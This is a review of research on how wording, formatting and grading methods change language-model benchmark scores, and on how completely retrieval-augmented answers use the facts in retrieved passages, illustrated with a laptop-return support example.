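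A new template may greatly change the first token's probability without making the answer less complete, for example if the model begins with "To return your laptop" instead of "You can return it" but still gives all six facts. A small change can make answers less complete if it recurs. Raising the probability of stopping after each sentence from 0.10 to 0.12 changes its logarithm by only 0.18, but it lowers the chance of reaching a sixth sentence from 0.59 to 0.53, and a measurement at the first token would not detect this.

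Once two answers differ by a single word, each model continues from its own text, and the early difference can grow or fade. Aleksandrov and colleagues tested complete generated answers, but these were short lists of labels. Correcting the hidden states during generation recovered most of the gains from the two vector methods. The *Interactions* paper found the same four factors on a dataset that includes open-ended questions, but its score describes changes inside the model and does not count facts in the output.

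Sadrieh gives a related reason for scoring text that the model has written. When a test only compares the probabilities of given options, a model can appear stable because the right option stays slightly ahead under every template. When the same model writes freely, a change of template may still alter its first word, the form of its answer or whether it follows the instructions. Sadrieh's tasks mostly had short reference answers, so they do not show what happens to an answer with six required facts. Testing that requires an experiment that holds the passages fixed, changes the wording and counts the nuggets in the full answer.

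## Experiments that vary wording and format, and how the answers are scored

Most experiments on prompt sensitivity use questions with one short correct answer and no retrieved passages, so they cannot show directly which facts a model leaves out. They are still the largest tests of whether wording that works well for one model also works well for another. Liu and Chu's bound limits how much a change of wording can move the next token's probability, but measuring how much the score changes requires an experiment. The score also depends on the grading method, and some of the reported sensitivity comes from grading methods that marked correct answers wrong.

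### Changing punctuation, spacing and capital letters

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the words of a prompt the same and changed only its layout. A typical format is "Passage: … Answer: …". Their software, FormatSpread, varies the capitalization of the labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of answer options. In one task, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.4% when the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" were changed from capitals to lower case.

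The researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus that under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they highlight was 76 points, in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread.

Because the spread depends only on the two most extreme formats, it grows as testers try more formats. Testing twenty formats instead of ten would add at least 5 points to the spread for about 17% of the tasks. For GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. They also had to score GPT-3.5 differently from the open models, so its median is not directly comparable with the 7.5.

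A change of format could also reverse a comparison between two models. When one model led by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another in about 14% of cases. The rate was almost the same for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. Between LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, 76% of the reversals were statistically significant under both formats, so chance does not explain most of them.

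Results in one model were a weak guide to which format would work better in another. A format that beat another in LLaMA-2-7B also beat it in LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was 61%. This is early evidence of a model-prompt interaction, meaning that a format's effect depends on the model.

A developer also could not rely on improving a format step by step. The researchers changed one detail of a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as expected if the three scores were in random order.

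### Changing the words of the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording instead. For 25 tasks, they had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instruction and then removed the paraphrases that annotators judged incorrect. This left about 240 versions per task for simple language exercises and about 175 for harder reasoning problems. For 14 more tasks, they used paraphrases that people wrote after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them. The main comparison covered 16 open models, and a smaller one covered four OpenAI models.

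To measure how far the templates agreed on the ranking of models, they used a statistic called Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m templates each rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. W can be fairly high even when the templates disagree about which model is best. For example, if two templates rank three models and differ only in the order of the top two, the rank sums are 3, 3 and 6, and W = 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75.

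W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the 10 simple exercises and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

A one-word change could also push two closely related models in opposite directions. Flan-T5-large and Flan-T5-XL are two sizes of the same Google model, and one exercise asked them to write a word without a given letter:

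| Accuracy | "a word that excludes the letter" | "a word that lacks the letter" | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

If we split these scores into the same four terms we used for the two laptop templates, each interaction is 0.26 in size, while the average effect of the wording is only 0.05. Mizrahi and colleagues chose this pair because it is striking. But when they averaged over all the templates that differed only in this word, the substitution still lowered the smaller model's score by 28 points and raised the larger one's by 46.

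Results also depend on whether a model is scored on its best template or on its average over all templates. On an exercise about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 0.74 on their best templates, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15 over all templates. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best-template score for developers who will build one prompt into a product, provided they check the chosen template on new questions, and the average for describing how well a model performs across varied wording. Tuning each model's prompt separately can also change the ranking.

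All the models in these two studies are now old, and the scoring was strict. For the BIG-bench tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly. A model that replied "The answer is B" instead of "B" would be marked wrong, so a paraphrase of the prompt that led to the longer reply would score poorly.

### A task that leaves little room for grading errors

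Yes-or-no answers are much easier to grade. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models whether an item belonged to a list of three or four, as in "Does the set {Hearts, Diamonds, Clubs, Spades} contain the element North?" The study combined 2,880 templates, some in English and some in Python code, with 3,024 queries, so each model received about 8.7 million prompts, all asking for a one-word answer.

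Overall accuracy was high, from 94.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, but the errors depended on the combination of model and template. Many templates produced correct answers to every query in only one or two of the seven models. In one of the two groups of English templates, no template did so in all seven.

Some models also did much better when the list came before the question, and others when the question came first. A RAG developer has the same choice of whether to put the question before or after the passages. The order of the items within the list mattered too. Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered whether "East" was in the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades), but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades changed places.

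Grading problems can account for only a small part of these errors. The software could not classify about 0.14% of the answers, which contained either both a positive and a negative word or neither, and it counted them as wrong. The average error rate was about 1.4%, so these answers made up roughly a tenth of the errors.

Perfection is a demanding standard, though. If a model had a 0.1% chance of error on each query, independently of the others, a template would have only about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰²⁴) of getting all 3,024 queries right. Two templates can therefore have almost the same accuracy even though only one is perfect. The study shows that models fail on different combinations of wording and content, but the choice of template would make little practical difference for most uses of such a simple question.

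### The objection that graders create the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the evaluation method. A model may give the right answer under every template but phrase it differently, and a rigid scorer then accepts some phrasings and rejects others.

The experiment covered seven models: four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It used six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and three with free-form answers. Each question appeared in 12 templates, which varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer.

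For the multiple-choice questions, the usual method was likelihood scoring. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and takes the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model never writes an answer. Likelihood scoring needs access to these probabilities, so Hua and colleagues could apply it only to the four open models. For two of the free-form benchmarks, the usual method was to extract an answer from the model's text and compare it with the reference answer by fixed rules.

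The alternative was an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's full response, and checked whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

The change was largest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Guessing among four options would produce a score of 25%, but the model could evidently answer most of the questions when it wrote out its answers.

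Hua and colleagues also compared the rankings of the models. For each pair of templates they calculated Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. They then averaged ρ over all pairs of templates. For the four open models, the results were:

| Benchmark | Average ρ, likelihood scoring | Average ρ, LLM judge |
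|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring models have a correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. An average of 0.92 could therefore mean that 60% of template pairs gave identical rankings and the rest gave rankings that differed by one such swap.

An LLM judge was not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rule-based scorer could recognise mathematically equal expressions that were written differently. The average correlation for all seven models was 0.96 with either this scorer or the judge.

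Earlier results fit part of the objection. Sclar and colleagues mostly used a form of likelihood scoring, but they also checked whether the model's text began with the correct answer. Under this stricter rule, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also correlated, at 0.64 to 0.96, with how often the output matched any of the permitted options, right or wrong. Many of the bad formats evidently led the models to write something that the scorer could not match to any option.

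However, in the comparison by Hua and colleagues, only the judge grades text that the model has written. The fall in sensitivity on multiple-choice questions therefore reflects both a different kind of output and more flexible grading.

### How much sensitivity remains after better grading

The rankings on ARC-Challenge became stable partly because the models differed clearly in ability. With the judge scoring answers, Gemma-2 averaged 90.3%, Qwen2 85.9%, Ministral 83.5% and Llama-3.1 82.6%, with standard deviations across templates of about one point or less. A change of template was unlikely to move Gemma-2 out of first place, but it could swap the last two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation among the same four models was only 0.50 even with the judge. When models are similar in ability, a different template could still change which one a developer finds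 to be best.

Human graders provide a check that does not depend on an LLM judge. Hua and colleagues sampled 50 questions from each benchmark and took one model's answers under all 12 templates. The graders then marked each answer right or wrong:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
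| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

For 80 of the 300 questions, human graders, who could recognise a paraphrase, found that at least one template changed a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for almost half of the questions. The questions whose result stayed the same across templates include some that a model got wrong every time. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but they can also be read as evidence that templates do affect it.

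Average accuracy can be stable even when answers to individual questions are not. On the whole ARC-Challenge benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.005, but the result changed with the template on 7 of the 50 sampled questions.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* supports the same distinction. A fixed ranking of templates left 66% of the variation on individual questions unexplained in the smallest Qwen model and 41% in the 8B one, though the two models also had different kinds of training. Sadrieh's main score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, so some of the variation may also come from how the answers are phrased. A judge that compares meanings might find less variation.

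None of these tests counts omissions. If a new template cut the laptop reply from five facts to two, a right-or-wrong grader could give both versions the same score, whether it accepts every reply without mistakes or rejects every reply with fewer than six facts. So the low sensitivity that Hua and colleagues found for short answers does not show that longer RAG answers are equally complete under every template.

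### How reliable LLM judges are

Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge grading with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same results for most models. The clearest exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was the original judge and had therefore graded its own answers. Its standard deviation across templates was already small, and it fell by three quarters, from 0.020 to 0.005, when GPT-4o-mini did the grading.

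Deciding whether a long answer contains a particular fact is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference. Pradeep and colleagues tested GPT-4o on this task with the TREC 2024 RAG answers. It wrote the list of facts to look for, called nuggets, and marked which ones each answer supported. They used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting rankings with those from human assessors. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

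When each system's score was averaged over all topics, τ was 0.887, so the two methods agreed on about 94% of pairs of systems. Within a single topic, the average τ was only 0.490, or about 75% of pairs. These figures are for vital nuggets, and the human version used a list that GPT-4o drafted and people edited. When GPT-4o marked the answers against that edited list, the average τ within a topic rose to 0.662. An LLM judge can therefore give a fair picture of which system or template does better over many questions, but it is much less reliable for finding out why a particular answer scored badly.

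The judge and the human assessors also drew the line between full and partial support in different places. For the same answers and the same human-edited nuggets, they gave these labels:

| Label | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partial support | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No support | 57.9% | 54.1% |

Replacing the human assessors with GPT-4o lowers the answers' completeness scores by about 8 points under strict scoring, but raises them by almost 4 points if partial support also counts. The answers are identical in each case, so a comparison of two models is fair only if the same grader applies the same counting rule to both.

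A shared grader may still favour one model's style. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, found large differences between judges that chose the better of two reports. On the same 20 topics, one of their systems beat a baseline in 17.5% of comparisons according to GPT-5.6-Sol, 25.0% according to GPT-5.6-Terra and 45.0% according to GPT-5.6-Luna. Presentation order also mattered. In a comparison of two of their own systems, one won 37.7% of the decided cases when the judge saw its report first and 76.7% when the judge saw it second.

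Checking answers against a list of facts leaves less room for personal preference than choosing a winner, as these judges did. But if a nugget grader recognised facts more easily in bullet points than in paragraphs, a model that writes bullet points would still seem more complete.

### Longer answers and nugget coverage

Rigid scorers can miss facts that an answer contains. The weakness of nugget scoring is that it credits each required fact but doesn't penalize unnecessary text. If the shop's model copied all the retrieved passages into its reply, its evidence use rate would be 1.00, but the customer would still have to search for the instructions.

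In the TREC 2026 RAG evaluation, systems wrote reports of up to 1,024 words. Zendel and colleagues found that longer reports on the same topic tended to cover more of the required facts. The average rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 on 17 topics for which people had listed the required facts, and 0.72 on 25 other topics for which the lists were generated automatically. The same language model graded both sets, so the grader cannot explain the gap. The automatic lists may include more minor details, which long reports are more likely to mention, but the topics also differed.

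The correlation does not show that adding words makes an answer more complete, because the systems that wrote longer reports also used different models and search methods. The shortest reports averaged 389 words and had the lowest coverage, but among the longer reports, length did not predict coverage well. Two systems that averaged 834 and 937 words covered the same share of the vital items on the 17 topics (0.892), while one that averaged 883 words covered 0.790.

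Human readers did not always prefer the more complete report. Zendel and colleagues compared two systems side by side on the same 17 topics, one based on the open model GLM-5 and the other on GPT-5.6-Sol. The GLM-5 reports averaged 805 words and covered 82% of all the required items, while the GPT-5.6-Sol reports averaged 951 words and covered 89%. Assessors still preferred the GLM-5 report on 13 of the 17 topics. The GLM-5 reports were easier to read, but neither length nor readability predicted which topics GLM-5 won. On the other 25 topics, assessors listed the important facts before comparing the reports, and they tended to prefer the GPT-5.6-Sol reports, though the margin was not statistically clear.

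A template that makes one model write twice as much may raise its completeness score by adding facts that customers hardly need. The answer is then more complete, but it may not be more useful.

### Which differences a better grader removes

Suppose that the shop's retriever now finds all six facts about returning a laptop. Four invented replies would fare as follows under three methods of grading:

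| Reply | Exact wording of each fact | Right-or-wrong judge | Nugget grader | Is information missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts, with "thirty days" instead of "30 days" | 5/6 | Right | 6/6 | No |
| Two of the six facts, both correct | 2/6 | Depends on the judge's instructions | 2/6 | Yes |
| "I could not find this." | 0/6 | Wrong | 0/6 | Yes |
| All the passages, copied in full | 6/6 | Probably right | 6/6 | No, but it is hard to find |

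If a new template changes a model's reply from "30 days" to "thirty days", exact matching will wrongly count the fact as missing, while a grader that compares meanings will count it as present. The same applies when a scorer looks for a fact in a numbered list but the model has put it in a sentence.

How much a format error matters depends on how the reply will be used. A table in place of plain sentences may do no harm if a person reads it, but a reply in the wrong format can be useless to another program even if every fact is there. In that case the rigid scorer is right to fail the reply, and the sensitivity that Hua and colleagues would attribute to the scorer is a real problem for the developer.

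A template that cuts the reply from six facts to two, or leads the model to decline to answer, changes what the customer learns. Better grading can only measure this loss more accurately.

Zendel and colleagues describe a case in which a report actually lost content. GLM-5 wrote a 922-word draft on legal rules for the use of AI in hiring. The instructions for the review step were to add a citation to the opening sentence and keep the rest of the report. GLM-5 returned only the corrected sentence, 21 words long, and the software accepted it as the complete new version. The final report covered none of the required facts. A similarly designed system that used GPT-5.6-Sol covered all of them.

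## Experiments with the retrieved passages held fixed: which facts reach the answer

When two models receive the same passages and the same question, retrieval cannot explain why one of them leaves out a fact. The difference must come from the models, the instructions or chance. Holding the passages fixed shows what a model does with a fact in its prompt, but not how often a real retriever would put the fact there.

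Experiments that hold the passages fixed can leave out many retrieval failures. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) retrieved five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions. For 933 questions (39%), none of the five was a page known to contain the answer, so they replaced the fifth page with one that did. For those questions, the models had better evidence than the retriever had found.

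### Rewriting passages without losing the answer

Ross and colleagues used this set-up to test whether the form of a passage matters when its content stays the same. They compared the original pages with thirteen rewritten versions, including extracts, summaries, paraphrases and lists of separate facts. Four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answered each question in at most 100 tokens, and a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judged the answers.

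The same judge measured answer retention, the share of answer-bearing pages that still supported the known answer after rewriting. The table shows the original pages, five of the rewritten versions and, for comparison, the models' accuracy without any pages:

| Version of the pages | Length (% of original) | Retention | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
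| Original | 100 | 98.6% | 81.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3.3 70B | 105.3 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| List of facts by Gemma 3 27B | 119.0 | 98.8% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 73.6% | 80.3% |
| Text with about half its words deleted | 47.0 | 98.5% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 77.6% |
| Short summary aimed at the question, by Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7 | 95.2% | 80.8% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.7% |
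| Extract chosen by keyword matching | 3.6 | 52.8% | 60.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 58.9% |
| No pages | – | – | 40.0% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 51.7% |

Paraphrasing every paragraph or turning prose into a list barely changed accuracy. The short summaries and the keyword extracts were both under 4% of the original length, but the summaries kept the answer far more often, and Qwen scored 20 points higher with them. Ross and colleagues conclude that retention, meaning how often the rewritten text keeps the answer, largely determines accuracy, and that wording, structure and length matter little when retention is high. With the keyword extracts, accuracy was higher than retention because the models already knew some answers and found others in the remaining pages.

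Form had a small effect. Deleting about half the words made the text hard to read, but it still contained the answer almost as often as the original. Gemma's accuracy still fell by 4.2 points, while Mistral Nemo's rose by 2.6.

The additional pages also lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy more than the other models'. With only the answer-bearing page, Mistral Nemo scored 84.8% and Llama 84.0%. With all five pages, Mistral Nemo fell to 73.9% and Llama to 80.0%, a six-point gap that a single-page comparison would have missed. Five copies of the answer-bearing page, which added no new information, lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy to 80.8%. Length or repetition therefore accounts for part of its loss, but Ross and colleagues could not identify the whole cause.

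Newer models can differ even more in this respect. *VELD-QA* (2026), which tests question answering over images of pages from long documents, compared each model's score when it received only the pages with the evidence and when it received three retrieved pages that included all of them. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points with the extra pages, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. The prompt and image resolution were the same in both conditions. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

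*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the benefit of ideal evidence a model keeps when the evidence comes in another form. In a controlled task, three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters kept 52% to 58% of the benefit when they read the full long context, but 84% to 99% when they read a compact set of retrieved passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, all three did better with the full context than with the retrieved passages. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the shorter version still contains the facts needed to answer the question.

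Each question in Ross and colleagues' test needed only one short answer, so their result is weak evidence about the laptop question, whose answer needs six facts. If a summary kept each fact 95.2% of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all six 74% of the time (0.952⁶). Ross and colleagues do not extend their finding to long answers or to questions that combine several documents.

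### Formatting that changes individual answers

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*. A spurious feature is a property of a passage, such as its format, that has no bearing on the answer. The researchers retrieved 100 documents for each of 1,000 questions and gave the model one document at a time, in its original form and in altered versions. They discarded altered versions that a language model judged to have changed the meaning, or that no longer contained the answer word for word.

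Instead of comparing only average accuracy, they counted how often a change in the document turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. These are results for Mistral-7B on documents that contained the answer, for questions that the model could also answer without help:

| Change to the document | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
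| Simpler wording | 7.3% | 7.7% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3.1 70B | 5.9% | 6.5% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Markdown format | 4.0% | 3.5% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| HTML format | 9.3% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 65.2% |

Simpler wording changed whether the answer was right in 15% of cases, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy rose by less than half a point.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from this difference in metric. The studies agree on average accuracy after paraphrasing. Ross and colleagues did not report how many individual answers changed between the original pages and each rewritten version, so their averages could have stayed stable even if as many answers changed as Yang and colleagues found.

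The two studies also differ in design. Ross and colleagues gave the model five pages, so if it missed the answer in one, it could sometimes find it in another. Yang and colleagues gave it a single document. Both studies took their questions from Google's Natural Questions and tested Llama 3.1 8B, but their other models were different. Only Yang and colleagues tried HTML and JSON, the two formats that clearly lowered Mistral-7B's average accuracy, so Ross and colleagues' study offers no evidence against that finding.

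Grading explains less of the difference. Yang and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained a correct answer string, which can penalise a paraphrase. On a second set of questions, they also used an LLM judge. Llama 3.1 8B's result stayed the same in 87.5% to 97.0% of cases with string matching and 85.0% to 93.3% with the judge, depending on the type of change, so more flexible grading did not remove the sensitivity.

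Larger models also differed from one another. Yang and colleagues tested them on cases in which both small models had been unstable. After changes of style, DeepSeek-V3's result stayed the same in 96.5% of these cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 78.5%. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, was less stable than DeepSeek-V3, at 84.5%. Because the cases were chosen for instability, these figures overstate how often changes of style normally matter.

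Both studies changed the passages, which are only one part of the prompt. Ross and colleagues leave open whether their finding applies to the format of instructions. A model that handles a list of facts as well as a paragraph may still respond strongly to "be concise", because that phrase is an instruction about length.

### From retrieved passages to medical answers

Researchers can measure omissions directly when a question requires several facts. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 medical questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Both models received the same task instructions and the same 16 passages for each question. The researchers divided the expert answers into 1,924 must-have statements, equivalent to nuggets, and 18 medical students and doctors checked the passages and responses.

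The 16 passages together covered 40.7% of the must-have statements. The passages that GPT-4o cited covered 30.6%, and those that Llama cited covered 22.1%. GPT-4o's citations covered about three quarters of what the search had found, and Llama's just over half. Llama's figure is low partly because the annotators could identify no reference in 39 of its 200 responses, compared with 15 of GPT-4o's, and the researchers counted these responses as citing nothing.

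The researchers sorted the must-have statements into three groups to see whether citation was associated with completeness. They then compared each model's responses with those it wrote without passages. A fully stated fact counted as 1 and a partly stated one as 0.5.

| Was there evidence, and did the model cite it? | GPT-4o without passages | GPT-4o with passages | Llama without passages | Llama with passages |
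|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the passages, and the model cited it | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Evidence in the passages, but the model did not cite it | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| No evidence in the passages | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Both models stated more of the required facts when they cited the evidence and fewer when they did not. When the passages lacked the evidence, Llama's completeness fell by 7.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.7. Compared with GPT-4o, Llama apparently left out more of what it could have said without passages. Across all statements, RAG lowered Llama's completeness by 5.3 points and GPT-4o's by 0.3. The passages may have lowered completeness because only 21.8% of them contained any required information.

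The link between citation and completeness does not prove that citing a passage makes an answer more complete. A model normally adds a citation to a statement it was already going to make, so the facts it includes are more likely to end up in the cited group.

The researchers did not report the evidence use rate, but the table allows a rough estimate. If partly stated facts count as half, the rate lies between the figures for cited and uncited evidence, which gives 58.8% to 66.8% for GPT-4o and 50.7% to 57.1% for Llama. However, both models stated a similar share of the same facts without seeing any passages, so a high rate can reflect what a model already knew as well as what it read.

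The choice of required facts adds some uncertainty. Doctors marked them for the patient questions, but GPT-4o selected them from expert explanations for the exam questions. A medical student who checked 293 statements agreed with GPT-4o's selection 80.9% of the time.

### How much of the evidence models use

Ru and colleagues measured the evidence use rate directly, on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. They combined four models with two retrievers, and all the models received the same passages from a given retriever:

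| Evidence use rate | Older keyword retriever | Newer embedding retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.2% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.9% | 55.2% |

The better retriever raised the share of required facts in the passages from 74.0% to 83.5%, but each model's evidence use rate changed by less than two points. GPT-4's rate was 6.5 points above the small Llama model's with the keyword retriever and 5.4 points above it with the embedding retriever. These figures are close to the estimates for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B from the medical study, although the models and questions differed.

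Ru and colleagues also tested a prompt that asked the models to use the passages better and pay less attention to noise. It raised the evidence use rate from 59.2% to 63.7%. But incorrect claims that came from the passages also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1% of all claims in the answers, so the models included more irrelevant material along with the required facts. These averages do not show whether every model benefited equally.

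Tu and colleagues found a much lower rate of about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B, and asking for longer answers did not change it. Their more successful approach was to ask the model to criticise its first answer and name the documents it had underused. They then told it to write a new answer from the same ten documents, with attention to those it had named. To see how far this kind of help could go, they also tried prompts based on the answer key:

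| Prompt | Evidence use rate | Share of factual sentences that the cited documents support |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.326 | 0.703 |
| Second answer, guided by the model's own criticism | 0.376 | 0.652 |
| Second answer, guided by a list of documents that contain the missing facts | 0.383 | 0.672 |
| Second answer, with the text of the missing facts in the prompt | 0.771 | 0.413 |

A second round of self-criticism raised the evidence use rate to 0.391, but a third lowered it. The passages had not changed, so at least some of the first answer's omissions were avoidable. The model's own criticism worked nearly as well as the list based on the answer key. Neither came close to the last prompt, which supplied the missing facts and is not usable in practice. With that prompt, the model restated the facts but often could not identify which document they came from.

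One round of self-criticism also raised the rate by 0.062 on a second collection of 50 questions. But a model that already includes most of the evidence would have less to gain.

### Different pipelines with the same search systems

A pipeline is the sequence of searches, prompts and other steps that leads to an answer. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) compared four pipelines, all based on the same Llama 70B model, with each of 15 search systems. Each pipeline could process up to 50 documents. Two were versions of GPT Researcher, which searches and then writes a report. One version used a single query and the other used three. The third pipeline, Bullet List, extracts key facts from each document and then groups them. The fourth, built with LangGraph, searches repeatedly to fill gaps and revises its draft.

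On a set of short questions, Bullet List covered more nuggets than the one-query version of GPT Researcher with each of the 15 search systems, by about 8 points on average. Bullet List extracts facts before writing, which may help a model avoid omissions. However, it also wrote ten search queries of its own, so the two systems received different passages even when they used the same search system. The experiment therefore cannot separate better searching from better use of the passages.

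On 19 more complex report topics, the order of the pipelines depended on the grading software. Averaged over the 15 search systems, the results were:

| Pipeline | Nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Information recall, MiRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT Researcher, three queries | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Bullet List | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LangGraph | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Bullet List ranked first under Auto-ARGUE and last under MiRAGE. Auto-ARGUE credits a fact only if the report cites a document that contains it, while MiRAGE's recall score does not require a citation. A pipeline that cites its sources well can therefore seem more complete under Auto-ARGUE even if it states no more facts than another pipeline. The two programs also differ in how they break up and check the facts, so citation may not fully explain the reversal.

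The pipelines also depended on the search system to different degrees. Across the 15 systems, the correlation between search-result coverage and report coverage was 0.81 for the one-query version of GPT Researcher but only 0.29 for LangGraph, which can search again when its first results are poor.

### Varying the instructions and the model together

To find out whether an instruction makes one model more complete and another less so, an experiment has to vary both the instruction and the model while the passages stay the same. Most of the available studies vary only one of them:

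| Study | Models | Instructions | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 4 | Same for all | One short answer |
| *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* | 2 | Same for both | Required facts |
| Ru and colleagues | 4 | Varied in a separate test | Required facts |
| Tu and colleagues | 1 | Varied | Required facts |
| Samuel and colleagues | 1 | Varied as part of the pipeline | Required facts |

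Several other studies come closer but measure something else. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) tests eight combinations of pipeline features on each of two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and grok-4.3, and rates completeness from 1 to 5, but it does not vary the wording of the instructions. Its reference answers came from the researchers' own system with every feature switched on, which could favour similar configurations.

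*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (2026) compares 24 templates, including one that instructs the model to draft an answer, check it for accuracy and completeness, and refine it. But the judge scores correctness and reasoning, with no separate score for omissions.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) varies both the model and the template. Models with up to 7 billion parameters failed to extract the correct answer 85% to 100% of the time, even from a passage certain to contain it. This pattern held across three model families and three templates. It is hard to reconcile with Ross and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.0% of questions correctly from the answer-bearing page. The small difference in model size seems unlikely to explain the gap, so the questions or the scoring probably matter too. The study scores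 short answers and does not count how many facts an answer contains.

*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match. It tested six models with six wordings of the instructions. Each model received up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and was asked to write about the article's topic. The paper measured context recall, the share of these sentences that the answer restated. This measure resembles the evidence use rate, except that it treats every sentence as required.

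All six models used the beginning of the text most and the end least when given the basic instruction, "With this information, tell me about [Topic]". Shuffling the sentences changed this pattern only slightly, so it did not arise simply because Wikipedia articles put important facts first. This suggests that a model answering for the computer shop may be more likely to omit the charger or the refund date if those facts come last.

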